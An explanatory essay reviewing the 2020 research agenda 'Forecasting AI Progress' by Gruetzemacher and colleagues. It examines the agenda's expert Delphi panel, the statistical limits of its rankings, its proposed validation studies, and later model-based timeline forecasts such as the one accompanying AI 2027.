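# "Forecasting AI Progress: A Research Agenda" by Gruetzemacher and colleagues

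## How the agenda was made, 2019 to 2021

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) is a research agenda for studying how quickly artificial intelligence will advance. Its authors are Ross Gruetzemacher, then at Auburn University, Florian Dorner, Niko Bernaola-Alvarez, Charlie Giattino and David Manheim. They asked a panel of experts which questions the field should take up first and which methods it should use, had the experts score the pooled suggestions, and then proposed studies based on the results. The question that scored highest for importance was how to validate forecasts of AI progress, or the methods behind them, against what happened. The second was how to turn forecasts into something decision makers can act on. The experts ranked hybrid methods, which use both data-driven models and human judgment, first among methods.

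The authors had a practical motive. People who work on AI safety or governance have to choose projects now, and the choice depends partly on what they expect AI to be able to do in five or twenty years. In 2020 many of them cared about forecasting but few had published on it, and as far as the authors knew, nobody had yet drawn up a research agenda for it.

### AI forecasting before 2020

Forecasters usually divide their techniques into statistical and judgmental methods. Statistical methods compute a forecast from data, most simply by extending a trend. Judgmental methods rely on people's estimates, which researchers can collect through surveys, prediction markets (where people bet on outcomes) or tournaments (where they compete to forecast most accurately). Gruetzemacher and colleagues place scenario analysis, which works out several possible futures, in neither group.

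A forecasting target is the event or quantity that a forecast is about. It is of little use unless people can later agree on whether the event happened or what the quantity was. An indicator is a measured variable, such as the computing power used to train a model, whose trend may help predict future progress. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems.

The field's best success was a forecast about chess. In the 1995 edition of their AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly forecast that a program would overtake the best human player in 1997, the year IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. Chess was unusually easy to forecast because players and programs share one rating scale, the data went back three decades, and the ratings measured almost exactly what people wanted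 to forecast. Most forecasters were asking about machine intelligence in general, which had no such scale.

Researchers mostly used surveys to forecast AI timelines, meaning when some advanced level of AI will arrive. Donald Michie had polled the audience of a lecture series in London as early as 1972, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues count twelve major surveys since 2006, five of them academic studies of experts. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) summarizes several. In a 2012 survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, the median date for an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence" (loosely, machines that can do what human workers do) was 2040. Toby Walsh's two groups of experts gave medians of 2065 and 2061. A 2016 survey led by Katja Grace, with 352 responses, produced forecasts of 45 years for high-level machine intelligence and 120 years for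 AI that outperforms people at all jobs, although the two questions were meant to be logically equivalent.

If a change of wording moves the median by 75 years, the experts were probably not relying on a settled model of how AI develops. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee ran their own survey at three AI conferences in 2018. The median forecast among 164 complete responses was an even chance that AI could do 90% of paid human tasks within 25 years. Another large survey, with Giattino as a coauthor, was conducted in late 2019 and reported by Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) in *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers*.

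The field had less statistical work. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI had shown in 2018 that the computing power behind landmark AI systems was doubling about every 3.5 months, and others had tracked DeepMind's operating costs or the falling amount of computation needed to repeat an old result. These trends were easy to extend, but nobody had a good way to work out what they implied about the abilities of future systems.

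The usual citation on the accuracy of past AI forecasts was Armstrong and Sotala (2012), *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. They examined 95 timeline predictions and concluded that experts contradicted one another, that experts' predictions looked the same as non-experts', and that the most commonly predicted date was 15 to 25 years away. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that the comparison of experts with non-experts was invalid because Armstrong and Sotala had mistaken a spreadsheet column about how each person reached a prediction for one about who was an expert. Ray Kurzweil and several others were counted in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

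The predictions still disagree after Grace's correction. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* notes that they range over about a century, so many of them must be wrong, though the distribution as a whole could still be informative. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite Armstrong and Sotala's work when they judge most earlier AI forecasts to have been ineffective, but they do not cite Grace's correction. Their judgment is still fair, though it has less support than the citation suggests, because the spread of predictions cannot show whether AI experts forecast better than anyone else.

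### From a dissertation to a panel

The research agenda began as a by-product of Gruetzemacher's dissertation, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2020), in which he tried out a range of forecasting techniques to see which might work for AI with the potential to transform society. The agenda came out of his trial of the Delphi technique, in which experts answer questions anonymously in rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. He wanted to know whether the technique could generate good targets for prediction markets and tournaments.

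The preprint's acknowledgements point to a second source of support, the AI Safety Research Program, which ran for students and junior researchers from October 2019 to March 2020. According to the AI Safety Research Program's *AISRP 2019*, 20 of 44 applicants got places. They formed six teams at a workshop near Oxford, worked remotely for ten weeks, and met again near Prague to draft reports. Gruetzemacher and colleagues looked up their experts' citation counts on 15 February 2020, which fits the program's dates.

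Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, developed the Delphi technique during the Cold War. The worked example in Helmer (1967), *Analysis of the Future*, is an AI forecast. RAND asked a panel when a machine would be able to understand standard IQ tests and score above 150. The first estimates ran as late as 2100. The organizers then sent everyone the median and the interquartile range (the span of the middle half of the answers) and invited them to reconsider. Anyone who stayed outside that range had to give a reason. The organizers circulated these reasons in the third round and the objections to them in the fourth. The final median was 1990, with an interquartile range of 1985 to 2000.

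This method is attractive because, unlike in a meeting, nobody defers to the loudest person or has to retract an opinion in public. But convergence doesn't guarantee accuracy. No machine had met Helmer's description by 1990 or by 2000.

Delphi practice has become less strict since then. *Use of Delphi in health sciences research* (Shang, 2023) lists four defining features: anonymity, repeated rounds, controlled feedback and a statistical summary of the group's answers. Studies typically run two or three rounds, the first with open questions and the later ones with numerical ratings. Researchers in fields such as nursing, art therapy and school counseling had already used versions of the technique to set research agendas, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues adapted those versions.

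They identified 32 people to invite, nearly all with a background in economics, technological forecasting or AI forecasting. Fifteen took part, nine of them only after a reminder. The first questionnaire had four open questions:

1. Is forecasting AI progress a well-defined research topic, or could it become one?
2. Which questions should researchers in the field put first?
3. Which methods should they use to answer them?
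4. Which relevant topics are important but neglected?

Four facilitators merged duplicate answers, paraphrased the rest and grouped related questions into clusters. They ordered the clusters mainly by how many answers had touched on each. They then put the result in a shared online document and invited the experts to comment and debate anonymously. The authors had added this discussion to the technique, but it drew only two minor comments.

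In the second round, the experts received a spreadsheet with 38 questions and 29 methods to rate from 1 to 5 for both importance and feasibility, a total of 134 ratings per person. Twelve of the fifteen experts returned scores, and the facilitators accepted incomplete sheets.

### Who answered, and what the scores can bear

Of the 15 experts who took part, five came from academia, four from industry, four from nonprofits and two from government. The 17 who did not reply were seven academics, four people from industry and six from nonprofits. The two groups look fairly similar by employer, but their publication records differ. All 17 nonrespondents had published on the topic, compared with ten of the 15 respondents. The other five respondents helped to develop forecasting platforms, such as prediction markets, and were active in forecasting AI progress. The nonrespondents were also cited more,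 with a median of 2,088 citations against 1,195 for the ten respondents who had published.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners seem overrepresented and that self-selection probably affected the results, but they still consider the panel broadly representative of the people they invited. The ratings of prediction markets slightly support this view, because a panel skewed this way should favor them, yet the experts scored them below the average method for importance. However, only eight people rated that item, and they cannot be identified from the published scores.

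No item in the second round received a rating from all twelve experts. For importance, each question had between seven and eleven raters, and each method had between two and nine, with three methods having only two. The number of raters is unclear for hybrid methods, the top-scoring item on the list. The results table lists six ratings for importance and five for feasibility, but one passage in the appendices gives the number of raters as five and a footnote gives it as two.

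Shang warns that a panel of ten can be highly unstable, because each person supplies a tenth of the result. If one of the nine raters here changes a 3 to a 5, the item's mean rises by 0.22, enough to move it from the middle of the list into the top ten. Different experts also skipped different items, so two neighboring scores may come from different sets of people, some of whom score more harshly than others.

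The authors tried to correct for the gaps but found their efforts insufficient. They defend accepting incomplete sheets by noting that it kept 80% of the panel in the study. That is a reasonable trade, since dropout in this kind of study has ranged from none to 92%, by Shang's account, and a false consensus can form when dissenters leave. But an expert who thinks little of a method may also leave its row blank instead of giving it a 1, which would create the same distortion for that item.

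The list of questions from the first round began with "What are the most important forecasting targets?", but the facilitators mistakenly left that question off the rating sheet, so it received no score. The experts did rate the three narrower questions listed under it, and two of those reached the top ten for importance. The results therefore still cover the theme, but how the experts would have ranked the general question is unknown.

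The most serious departure from a standard Delphi is that the experts never saw the group's scores or had a chance to revise their own. They received the merged list as feedback on the first round, but their ratings were final once submitted. In *An international, Delphi consensus study to identify priorities for methodological research*, a study about trials of behavioral treatments, participants saw how the whole group had answered and could revise their own answers. Gruetzemacher and colleagues knew of this option, because they describe an earlier agenda, for school nursing in Florida, whose topics were ranked over two rounds. Because the online discussion was nearly empty, their process was close to an open questionnaire followed by a survey.

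A further round might have cleared up one oddity in the results. The experts rated a question about building a broader discipline for measuring AI, along the lines of psychometrics (the science of measuring human mental abilities), joint last for importance. Yet they rated a method with much the same purpose, combining benchmarks into measures that allow comparison with people, among the most important. The authors suspect that the wording caused the discrepancy. Helmer's procedure would have required people with outlying answers to explain them, which would have had a fair chance of revealing such a misunderstanding.

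Stopping early does have an advantage. Helmer himself observed that panelists without strong convictions drifted toward the median once they had to justify staying away from it, so some of the agreement in a full Delphi comes from people giving way. Twelve people who score alone at least give independent scores. The short version is also not unusual in exploratory work. *How psychedelic-assisted therapy works for depression* used one open round and one rating round, and left out the final ranking for that reason.

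Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the study exploratory and argue that even a self-selected panel represents a significant fraction of a very small research community. They also ask readers not to dismiss items with low scores, because at least one expert thought each item worth naming. These arguments justify the list itself, which needed only fifteen informed people with ideas, much better than they justify its order. A gap of a tenth of a point means very little, and only large differences deserve any weight.

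The authors posted *Forecasting AI Progress* as a preprint on 4 August 2020. The journal version (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2021) appeared with open access in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* in September 2021. Its abstract is nearly the same as the preprint's, but the authors cut a sentence about how the paper is organized. They also changed their claim that no published document gave an "objective overview" of the field, replacing "objective" with "balanced". The new word is easier to defend because the agenda is based on fifteen volunteers and a partly filled spreadsheet.

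## The questions the experts ranked highest, and the studies the authors proposed

Each score in *Forecasting AI Progress* is the panel's mean rating for one item, out of 5. The questions averaged 3.83 for importance and 3.35 for feasibility. These seven came top for importance:

| Question | Importance | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| How can researchers best validate forecasts of AI progress? | 4.62 | 3.84 |
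| How can forecasts inform decision makers and lead to measured interventions? | 4.54 | 3.34 |
| Which questions and targets matter for practical, near-term decisions? | 4.48 | 3.83 |
| Which performance metrics are relevant and most effective? | 4.26 | 3.54 |
| How can researchers judge the quality of a benchmark's signal? | 4.20 | 3.44 |
| How can they identify the most plausible paths to transformative AI? | 4.20 | 2.83 |
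| Which information hazards do AI forecasts create, and how should people guard or share the data? | 4.17 | 3.99 |

Validation matters because forecasters improve when they learn how their earlier forecasts turned out, and because people need track records to choose between methods. In 2020, few such records existed for AI because few people had made properly specified forecasts. Gruetzemacher and colleagues therefore relied on how methods had performed in technological and long-range forecasting, which they considered the two closest fields.

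A benchmark's signal is how much people can learn from a rise in its score about the progress they care about. An information hazard is true information that could do harm if it spread, such as a credible forecast that a dangerous capability could be developed soon and at low cost.

Four more questions complete the top group. The experts gave 4.14 to the question of how effective existing forecasting methods are (feasibility 4.02) and 4.12 to forecasting which human tasks machines could take over (feasibility 3.36). Two questions tied at 4.11: how to break abstract AI technologies into targets that are easier to forecast (feasibility 3.64), and which development scenarios are most probable (feasibility 2.86).

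### How much the order means

Few people rated each question and their ratings varied, so part of any gap between two mean ratings is due to chance. The usual measure of this chance variation is the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the ratings divided by the square root of the number of raters. Eight experts rated each of the top two questions, which were about the importance of validation and about informing decision makers. The standard deviations were 0.74 and 0.73, so each mean has a standard error of about 0.26. The two means differ by only 0.08, so their order could easily be due to chance.

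The same goes for most of the leading group. Validation scored 0.51 points higher than the two questions tied for tenth, which is about one and a half times the combined error (the square root of the sum of the two squared errors). Statisticians usually want a difference to be about twice the error before they take it seriously. The 1.28-point gap between validation and one of the low-scoring questions, about the effect of language processing on AI capabilities, meets that standard.

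This is only a rough guide. The formula assumes a random sample of raters, but these raters volunteered and chose which rows to fill in, and the standard error does not measure the bias this may have caused. Some of the same people probably rated both of the top questions, so comparing each person's two ratings would be a better test, but the authors published only summaries. The scale also stops at 5, and both medians are 5, so at least five of the eight raters gave each question the maximum. Anyone who gave both questions a 5 could not show that they thought one mattered more.

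The standard error falls by about 12% if the panel represents only the 32 people the authors invited, because the eight raters are then a quarter of the population.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues also write that validation was the most feasible question, but it ranks eighth in their own feasibility scores. The question of how to aggregate and report metrics ranks first, with 4.31. Validation does have the highest total when the two scores are added together (8.46, against 8.40 for aggregating metrics), and the authors may have meant something like that. Their recommendation to treat validation as the highest priority doesn't depend on the mistake, because validation's feasibility score is still well above average.

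### Long-range forecasts, timelines and language

The experts thought it important to know how effective long-term forecasting of AI can be. The question scored 4.10 for importance, and seven of its nine raters gave it at least a 4. But it scored only 2.13 for feasibility, the lowest of any question. Validation scored 3.84 for feasibility, and the difference between the two is about four times the combined error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

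Long-range forecasting methods take years to test. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* describes the ideal study as a series of experiments, each of which would test several methods on many long-range forecasts and take at least ten years to produce results. Researchers can study old forecasts instead, but most are worded too loosely to score rigorously. Testing methods on short-range forecasts is much quicker, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* shows that this can work for benchmark scores.

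Gruetzemacher and colleagues define near-term forecasts as looking less than two years ahead, mid-term forecasts as two to five years, and long-term forecasts as more than five. The experts did not have these definitions when they gave their ratings. One expert may have pictured six years and another fifty, so it is hard to say exactly what they thought infeasible. Nobody had defined "effective" either, and the authors later took it to mean a combination of accuracy and precision.

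More surprisingly, the question about the implications of AI timelines scored only 3.68, even though timeline surveys made up much of the existing work. The authors suspect that timelines are less valuable because they concern abstract, poorly defined notions such as high-level machine intelligence. Using forecasts to identify and reduce risks, which people often have in mind when they ask about timelines, scored 4.04, though only 2.88 for feasibility. The experts disagreed most about a "minimum viable timeline" for decision makers, presumably an early date by which strong AI has some modest chance of arriving. That question tied for last place with 3.00.

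The experts did not put timelines near the top, and several questions about measurement scored higher. But the score of 3.68 has a standard error of about 0.34, so it is indistinguishable from the average and does not show that the experts rejected timelines.

The question about language processing scored 3.34 for importance, which looks odd given that OpenAI published *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, at the end of May 2020. The experts probably gave their ratings before then, although a second round in June is possible. Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not date their two rounds, but their citation counts of 15 February already separate respondents from nonrespondents, which suggests that the first round was over by that date. Their comment on recent progress in language processing cites only work from 2019, and Gruetzemacher's dissertation, dated 20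 July, already treats the agenda as complete.

The experts were rating whether forecasters should make the question about language models a research priority, not forecasting how much those models would matter. They disagreed, with a standard deviation of 1.3. The authors offer another explanation, that general questions tended to score higher than specific ones. That fits the questions about scenarios and about modeling AI progress, but not the top of the list, where validation scored higher than the broader question about long-term forecasting, and performance metrics scored higher than the broader question about indicators.

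### Turning the questions into studies

The experts contributed questions, methods and ratings, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the studies themselves, drawing on their own experience and filling gaps they noticed along the way. They say that the survey results do not lead directly to research proposals. A high score for a question therefore does not mean the experts endorsed the study attached to it.

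The paper's most specific proposal is an experiment in decomposition, which means splitting a difficult forecast into parts that are easier to estimate. The forecaster would predict the average score on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, for a given date, such as 1 January 2021. The prediction would be based on the number of parameters (the values a model learns) in the largest trained model and the size in gigabytes of the largest cleaned dataset. The forecaster could, for example, fit a formula to past scores and sizes, extend both size trends to the chosen date, and use the formula to calculate the score.

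The GPT-3 paper had already reported something close to the first step. The researchers tested models of different sizes, giving them up to 32 worked examples per task but no further training, and found that the average SuperGLUE score rose steadily with model size. So size was a useful guide to performance within one family of models tested in the same way.

Model size was a poor guide to performance across model families. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and scored 71.8, while the best model with additional training on the tasks themselves scored 89.0. The first system to pass the human average of 89.8 was smaller than both. *DeBERTa* (2020) reports that this Microsoft model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size, had reached 89.9 by 29 December 2020, three days before the authors' example date. A forecaster who used the size of the largest model would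 have been measuring a system far from the top of the ranking.

The experiment would also have been too easy to pass. The best score in the GPT-3 paper was already 89.0, so a forecaster who assumed no change from May would have missed by only about a point. To learn anything about decomposition, researchers would have had to compare it with a simple baseline like that one, preferably on a benchmark with more room for improvement.

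SuperGLUE quickly lost its room for improvement. *SuperGLUE* (2019) reported that the best baseline trailed people by nearly 20 points, and the benchmark's creators expected the gaps to be hard to close. The average gap closed in about 19 months. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) points out that a better average did not mean that AI had surpassed people on every task, and suggests that researchers might soon need a harder test. On two of the tasks the human score was 100, so no system could have surpassed it. The panel's question about a benchmark's signal addresses a practical problem, because a single average can pass the human level while some of the abilities it covers remain well below.

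### Scoring old forecasts and comparing methods

For validation, the authors mainly suggest collecting old technology forecasts and scoring them. They point to a 2012 study by Mullins of the Tauri Group, a consultancy. The study covered computers but did not treat AI separately, and they propose obtaining its data and separating the AI forecasts from the rest. They would also welcome another collection of about 1,000 forecasts, the scale Mullins had intended.

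The authors argue for looking at technology separately, since forecasts seem to last longer in some fields than in others. Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner put the limit for geopolitical forecasts at roughly five years, whereas Moore's law, the regular growth in the number of transistors on a chip, held for nearly fifty. Gruetzemacher and colleagues add that even questions with the same horizon can differ greatly in difficulty. For example, it is easier to forecast whether the United States will exist in ten years than who its president will be. Nagy and colleagues had shown in 2013 that extending trends works for technology, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues knew of no evidence that this held for AI.

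Researchers can study old forecasts without waiting for new ones to come due, but scoring them requires judgment because someone has to decide what a vague prediction meant, usually when everyone already knows the outcome. The surviving forecasts may also be the more memorable ones. The authors therefore also recommend new studies with horizons of five to ten years, preferably using people with a record of forecasting well. Such a study could test whether people who are well calibrated over short periods (whose 70% forecasts come true about 70% of the time) are also well calibrated over long ones. If they are, researchers could have some evidence about the reliability of a long-term forecast before its date arrives. The authors leave open whether near-term progress can validate longer forecasts in this way, and the value of much quick validation work depends on the answer.

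They also suggest modeling how forecast accuracy changes with the horizon. A researcher would estimate the accuracy of different methods or experts, using the number of years ahead as one input, and could then apply the model to forecasts that have not yet come due. This would avoid some of the waiting, but it assumes that the pattern seen at shorter horizons continues at longer ones.

Another group of proposed studies would compare forecasting methods on the same questions. Metaculus is a website where people submit probabilities for future events, and it had a section for AI. The authors suggest running a Delphi with doctoral students in AI on the Metaculus questions, or giving similar students a survey and structured interviews near the date those questions close. Researchers could then see which method was most accurate. These studies follow from the panel's question about how well existing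 methods work, one of the few to score above 4 for both importance and feasibility.

A straight comparison between a student Delphi and Metaculus would be seriously flawed, however, because the participants differ as well as the methods, and either difference could explain a better result. Randomly assigning similar students to a Delphi or a survey would better isolate the method's effect. The authors chose students because there are few AI experts, and badly run studies could tire them out and make them refuse future invitations. They advise researchers who lack experience consulting experts not to practice on them.

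The same approach could produce forecasting targets. Experts would use a Delphi process to propose near-term questions, and researchers would later compare those questions and their outcomes with the ones on Metaculus. The targets have to be clear enough to settle, reasonably likely to happen soon, and informative about progress that matters.

### Usefulness, data and reading

A well-written target may still be useless to decision-makers. Gruetzemacher and colleagues therefore propose showing policy professionals and executives a set of past technology targets and their outcomes, and asking which targets would have helped them most. They think small samples would be enough, ideally in structured interviews. This study is the most direct response to the panel's second and third questions, and it would cost little. However, people who already know the outcomes may overrate the questions that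 turned out to matter. Asking some of them about unresolved targets, as the authors also suggest, would reduce this bias.

The authors propose testing different ways to communicate forecasts, including scenarios, and borrowing from fields such as climate and natural-disaster forecasting, where experts already have to explain probabilities to the public.

The authors propose a shared repository to address a different problem: few indicators have both enough data and a clear connection to something important. They want researchers to pool data on all proposed indicators, including social indicators as well as benchmarks and computing power. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues had proposed a similar project, the AIcollaboratory, in 2020.

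Even with a repository, choosing among the indicators would still be difficult, as the paper describes. The smoothest trends tend to be the hardest to interpret. A language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, falls regularly as developers use more computing power, but in 2020 nobody knew what a particular loss implied about the tasks a model could do. Scores on individual tasks are easier to interpret but often jump. In the GPT-3 paper, arithmetic improved sharply between the model with 13 billion parameters and the one with 175 billion. Extrapolating from the smaller models would have underestimated how well the largest one did arithmetic.

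The authors want literature reviews done before almost any of this work. The experts had named reviews as a method and rated them very feasible, though the authors overstate this when they call reviews the most feasible method. The authors themselves chose to put reviews first. They reasoned that a newcomer can write a useful review with few resources and learn the field while doing it, and they asked anyone who finished one to send it to them. The advice is sensible because the field's earlier work was scattered across journals, blogs and private documents, but a review can only collect validation that others have done, so somebody still has to score the forecasts.

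A reader of the online announcement of *Forecasting AI Progress* commented that making progress on the questions might be the harder step, and a member of the team agreed. The team was working on a few parts of the agenda in another project and invited others to collaborate on the rest.

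## The case for combining judgment with statistics

The panel also scored 29 methods for answering its questions. They averaged 3.64 for importance and 3.88 for feasibility. These ten include the five that scored highest for importance and some of the lowest:

| Method | Importance | Feasibility | Importance raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid methods | 4.52 | 3.78 | 6 |
| Identifying clear forecasting targets | 4.29 | 3.67 | 7 |
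| Combining benchmarks into measures that allow comparison with people | 4.20 | 3.60 | 5 |
| In-depth analysis of specific questions | 4.19 | 4.17 | 8 |
| Extrapolation | 4.07 | 4.40 | 6 |
| Expert adjustment | 3.80 | 4.60 | 5 |
| Delphi | 3.69 | 4.29 | 7 |
| Prediction markets | 3.18 | 3.71 | 8 |
| Forecasting tournaments | 2.99 | 3.93 | 8 |
| Calibration training | 2.79 | 3.98 | 7 |

Expert adjustment, in which people correct a model's forecast, had the highest feasibility score of any method. Among methods rated by at least three panelists, the panel disagreed most about prediction markets.

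Hybrid methods aside, the experts tended to prefer statistical methods to judgmental ones. Of the nine methods they rated most important, five were statistical and only one was judgmental. That one was identifying clear targets, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues concede is less a method than a part of consulting people well. In the first round, about 60% of the answers favored statistical methods, 25% judgmental ones and 15% hybrids, so it is a little surprising that hybrids came first in the second round.

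### How much support hybrid methods had

The authors give three different figures for how many experts rated hybrids (six, five and two). The figure of two cannot be right if the published scores are correct, because the mean and median of two ratings are always equal, and the results table lists a mean of 4.52 and a median of 5. Six fits well, since four ratings of 5, one of 4.1 and one of 3 would reproduce the mean, the median and the standard deviation of 0.83. The figure of five may come from the feasibility column, which one fewer expert filled in.

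With six raters, the standard error is 0.83/√6, or about 0.34, which is larger than hybrids' 0.23-point lead over the runner-up. "Forecasting AI Progress: A Research Agenda" reports that hybrids won by over half a standard deviation, but this seems to refer to the spread among the 29 average scores (about 0.44), which doesn't show how much of the lead is luck. If one expert had given hybrids a 3 instead of a 5, their score would have fallen to about 4.19, level with in-depth analysis in fourth place. Their lead over forecasting tournaments is more solid, at nearly three times the combined error.

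It is also unclear what the six experts were endorsing, because the rating sheet described hybrids only as "statistical and judgmental" and named no technique. Almost any careful forecast fits that description, since somebody has to choose the data and interpret the result. The general entries for statistical techniques and for judgmental techniques drew only two ratings each, so the scores do not allow a fair comparison of the three families.

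### What people can add to a trend

The argument for methods that combine judgment with statistics is stronger than the vote for them. Extrapolation works well when forecasters have a good indicator, as Russell and Norvig did with chess ratings. But they still had to judge that ratings were the right thing to plot, that the best human player's rating was the level to watch, and that the line would stay straight. Those judgments were easy in chess, but good indicators of AI progress in general are scarce.

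A forecaster also has to judge whether a trend will last, which depends on what is causing it. For example, after Moore's law had fitted the data for several years, the semiconductor industry's trade association wrote it into a formal roadmap, so companies were partly planning to meet the trend that forecasters were extending. The data points alone don't show this, but a forecaster who knows it has a reason to trust the trend for longer, and to doubt that a similar trend will last in a field with no such roadmap.

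Expert adjustment is the simplest way to use such knowledge. Suppose the best score on a benchmark was 40 two years ago, 50 last year and 60 this year. Extending the trend gives 70 for next year. An expert looks through the unsolved questions and notices that many depend on reading diagrams, which current systems do badly, so she lowers the forecast by 4 points to 66. If the best score turns out to be 67, the trend forecast was off by 3 points and the expert's by 1.

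One such success could be luck, but a forecaster who records both numbers every time can eventually learn whether the adjustments help. The expert must also avoid adjusting for things the trend already includes. If developers bought faster chips in each of the past two years, the trend already reflects faster chips, and adding points for next year's chips would count them twice.

People can easily make a good forecast worse. Gruetzemacher (2019), in *A Holistic Framework for Forecasting Transformative AI*, recommends expert adjustment for very uncertain problems, provided that forecasters guard against cognitive biases. He also cites studies that found that statistical methods forecast technology more accurately than other methods, and that computers and autonomous systems were among the most predictable subjects. This is a problem for hybrids, because a combination has to beat the better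 of the two methods, not just their average.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues also support the use of judgment by citing Tetlock, who made his name partly by showing how badly experts forecast politics but had come to see value in expert opinion about AI. They think his change of mind deserves extra weight because it went against his published views. It deserves some extra weight, but it is still one person's opinion and not a measurement of accuracy.

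### Two frameworks that nobody had tested

Gruetzemacher's 2019 framework is much more elaborate than expert adjustment. Its central technique is judgmental distillation mapping, which works like this:

1. Forecasters gather data and extended trends, people's forecasts, and scenarios for how AI might develop.
2. They put this material to experts in rounds of questionnaires and interviews. An expert might look at an extended trend, say whether it seems reasonable and explain any disagreement, which the forecasters can then raise with other experts.
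3. They condense the answers into a map. Each point on the map is a technology, and each arrow shows that one technology helps to bring about another, with a weight for how strongly.
4. For the technologies that are close enough to forecast directly, they obtain a range of possible dates with probabilities, using a Delphi, a prediction market or superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records).
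5. A computer picks a random date for each of these technologies from its range and follows the arrows to calculate when the later ones would arrive. It repeats this many times, and the spread of results is the forecast for technologies too remote to estimate directly.

The forecasters then pass the map to planners, who add political and economic factors through scenarios and role-playing games. The forecasters also use the map to choose better targets for the next round, perhaps a year later.

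The method relies mostly on judgment. Experts decide which technologies lead to which, and the simulation calculates what follows. If they leave out an important route to advanced AI, running more simulations will not correct the omission. The method is also expensive because it needs many experts and a team of skilled forecasters, as Gruetzemacher acknowledges. His sample map used randomly assigned dates to illustrate the format, and he suggested testing the method on targets one to three years away.

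Gruetzemacher and colleagues knew of only one other proposal that met their criteria for a holistic framework, Tetlock's "full-inference-cycle tournaments". In an ordinary tournament, people put probabilities on questions that somebody else has written. As the name suggests, Tetlock wanted tournaments to cover more of the reasoning than that one step. In 2017 he proposed the idea to IARPA, the research funding agency of the American intelligence services, but did not get funding.

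The agenda's lead author was therefore recommending his own framework, while the panel had voted only for hybrids in general. The authors did acknowledge that both proposals had "yet to be demonstrated in practice". In his dissertation abstract, Gruetzemacher describes two mapping techniques as "developed and demonstrated". The two statements are compatible if he had shown that people could carry out the techniques but not that the forecasts were accurate.

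### Judged inputs in a model: the AI 2027 forecast

Later forecasters mostly built models of AI development instead, with people's estimates as some of the inputs. An early example used a model by Ajeya Cotra, who estimated how much computing power it would take to train transformative AI, partly by analogy with the brain, and when somebody could afford it. With Cotra's own inputs in 2020, the chance that enough computing power would be available by 2050 was about 46%. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the chance fell to about 20% with inputs inferred from superforecasters' answers in a 2022 tournament.

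The superforecasters also directly forecast a roughly 21% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that artificial general intelligence existed. This is close to the model's lower estimate, but the two events differ, so the match may be a coincidence. The model gave 46% or 20% depending on whose judgments went in, so using it did little to resolve the disagreement.

The best-known later example accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 about AI becoming superintelligent within a few years. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) worked with the forecasting company FutureSearch to estimate when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder". They defined this as a system that could do the coding work of the company's best engineer 30 times as fast. The definition also required that the company could run 30 copies for every human engineer on 5% of its computing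 budget.

The forecasters' simpler model extends a trend in time horizons. The evaluation organization METR measures a time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. In the data, the starting point was 15 minutes at 80% success. The doubling time was about 7 months since 2019 and 3.5 months since 2024, and the forecasters settled on 4.5 months.

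The time horizon that a superhuman coder would need was a matter of judgment. Jurkovic's central estimate was a month and a half of work. Lifland's was ten years, mainly because real projects are messier than METR's tasks, and his 80% range ran from one month to 1,200 years. The forecasters also had to judge whether progress would speed up. They gave a 40 to 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. In that case, *n* doublings take 4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) months, which equals 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ). Before any other adjustment, the central estimates give these waiting times from March 2025:

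| Time horizon needed | Doublings from 15 minutes | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | about 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years (Lifland) | about 16 | 73 months | 37 months |

The forecasters' disagreement about the threshold shifts the forecast by more than two years if the doubling time is constant, but by only about eight months if doubling times shrink. With shrinking doubling times, any threshold is reached within 45 months, because the time horizon becomes infinite at that point. Critics objected that the forecasters had given little reason for choosing this particular curve. They also found that two different accelerating curves fitted METR's few data points about equally well, although one gave an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of only a few months. The forecasters therefore had to use judgment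 to choose between them.

Lifland gave more weight to a second model, which starts from the date when AI systems reach a very high score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The forecasters fitted a curve to past scores, assuming a maximum of 2.0, and the curve reached the required score of 1.5 in 2026. But they ran the simulation with their own date ranges, and Lifland's extended to January 2031. They then added the time needed to cross seven gaps between the benchmark and real work, such as handling large codebases or working without automatic feedback. Lifland and Jurkovic say they had better data for two of the gaps than for the rest. Lifland's central estimates for all seven add up to about 42 months, and FutureSearch's to about 75.

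Finally, the forecasters adjusted for factors outside the models, such as geopolitics. Lifland's medians from the two models were 2027 and 2028, but his overall median was 2030. Jurkovic moved from 2027 to 2028, and FutureSearch from 2032 to 2033. This is large-scale expert adjustment, although they published no calculation for it.

Lifland revised both models in May 2025, crediting Peter Johnson with suggesting or inspiring all the changes. The revisions made the median forecast 18 months later in the simpler model and 15 months later in the other. The largest change allowed for diminishing returns to software research, which alone added 13 and 8 months, respectively. The forecasts moved because Lifland had changed his mind about how to model AI systems, not because the systems had become less capable in the few weeks between versions.

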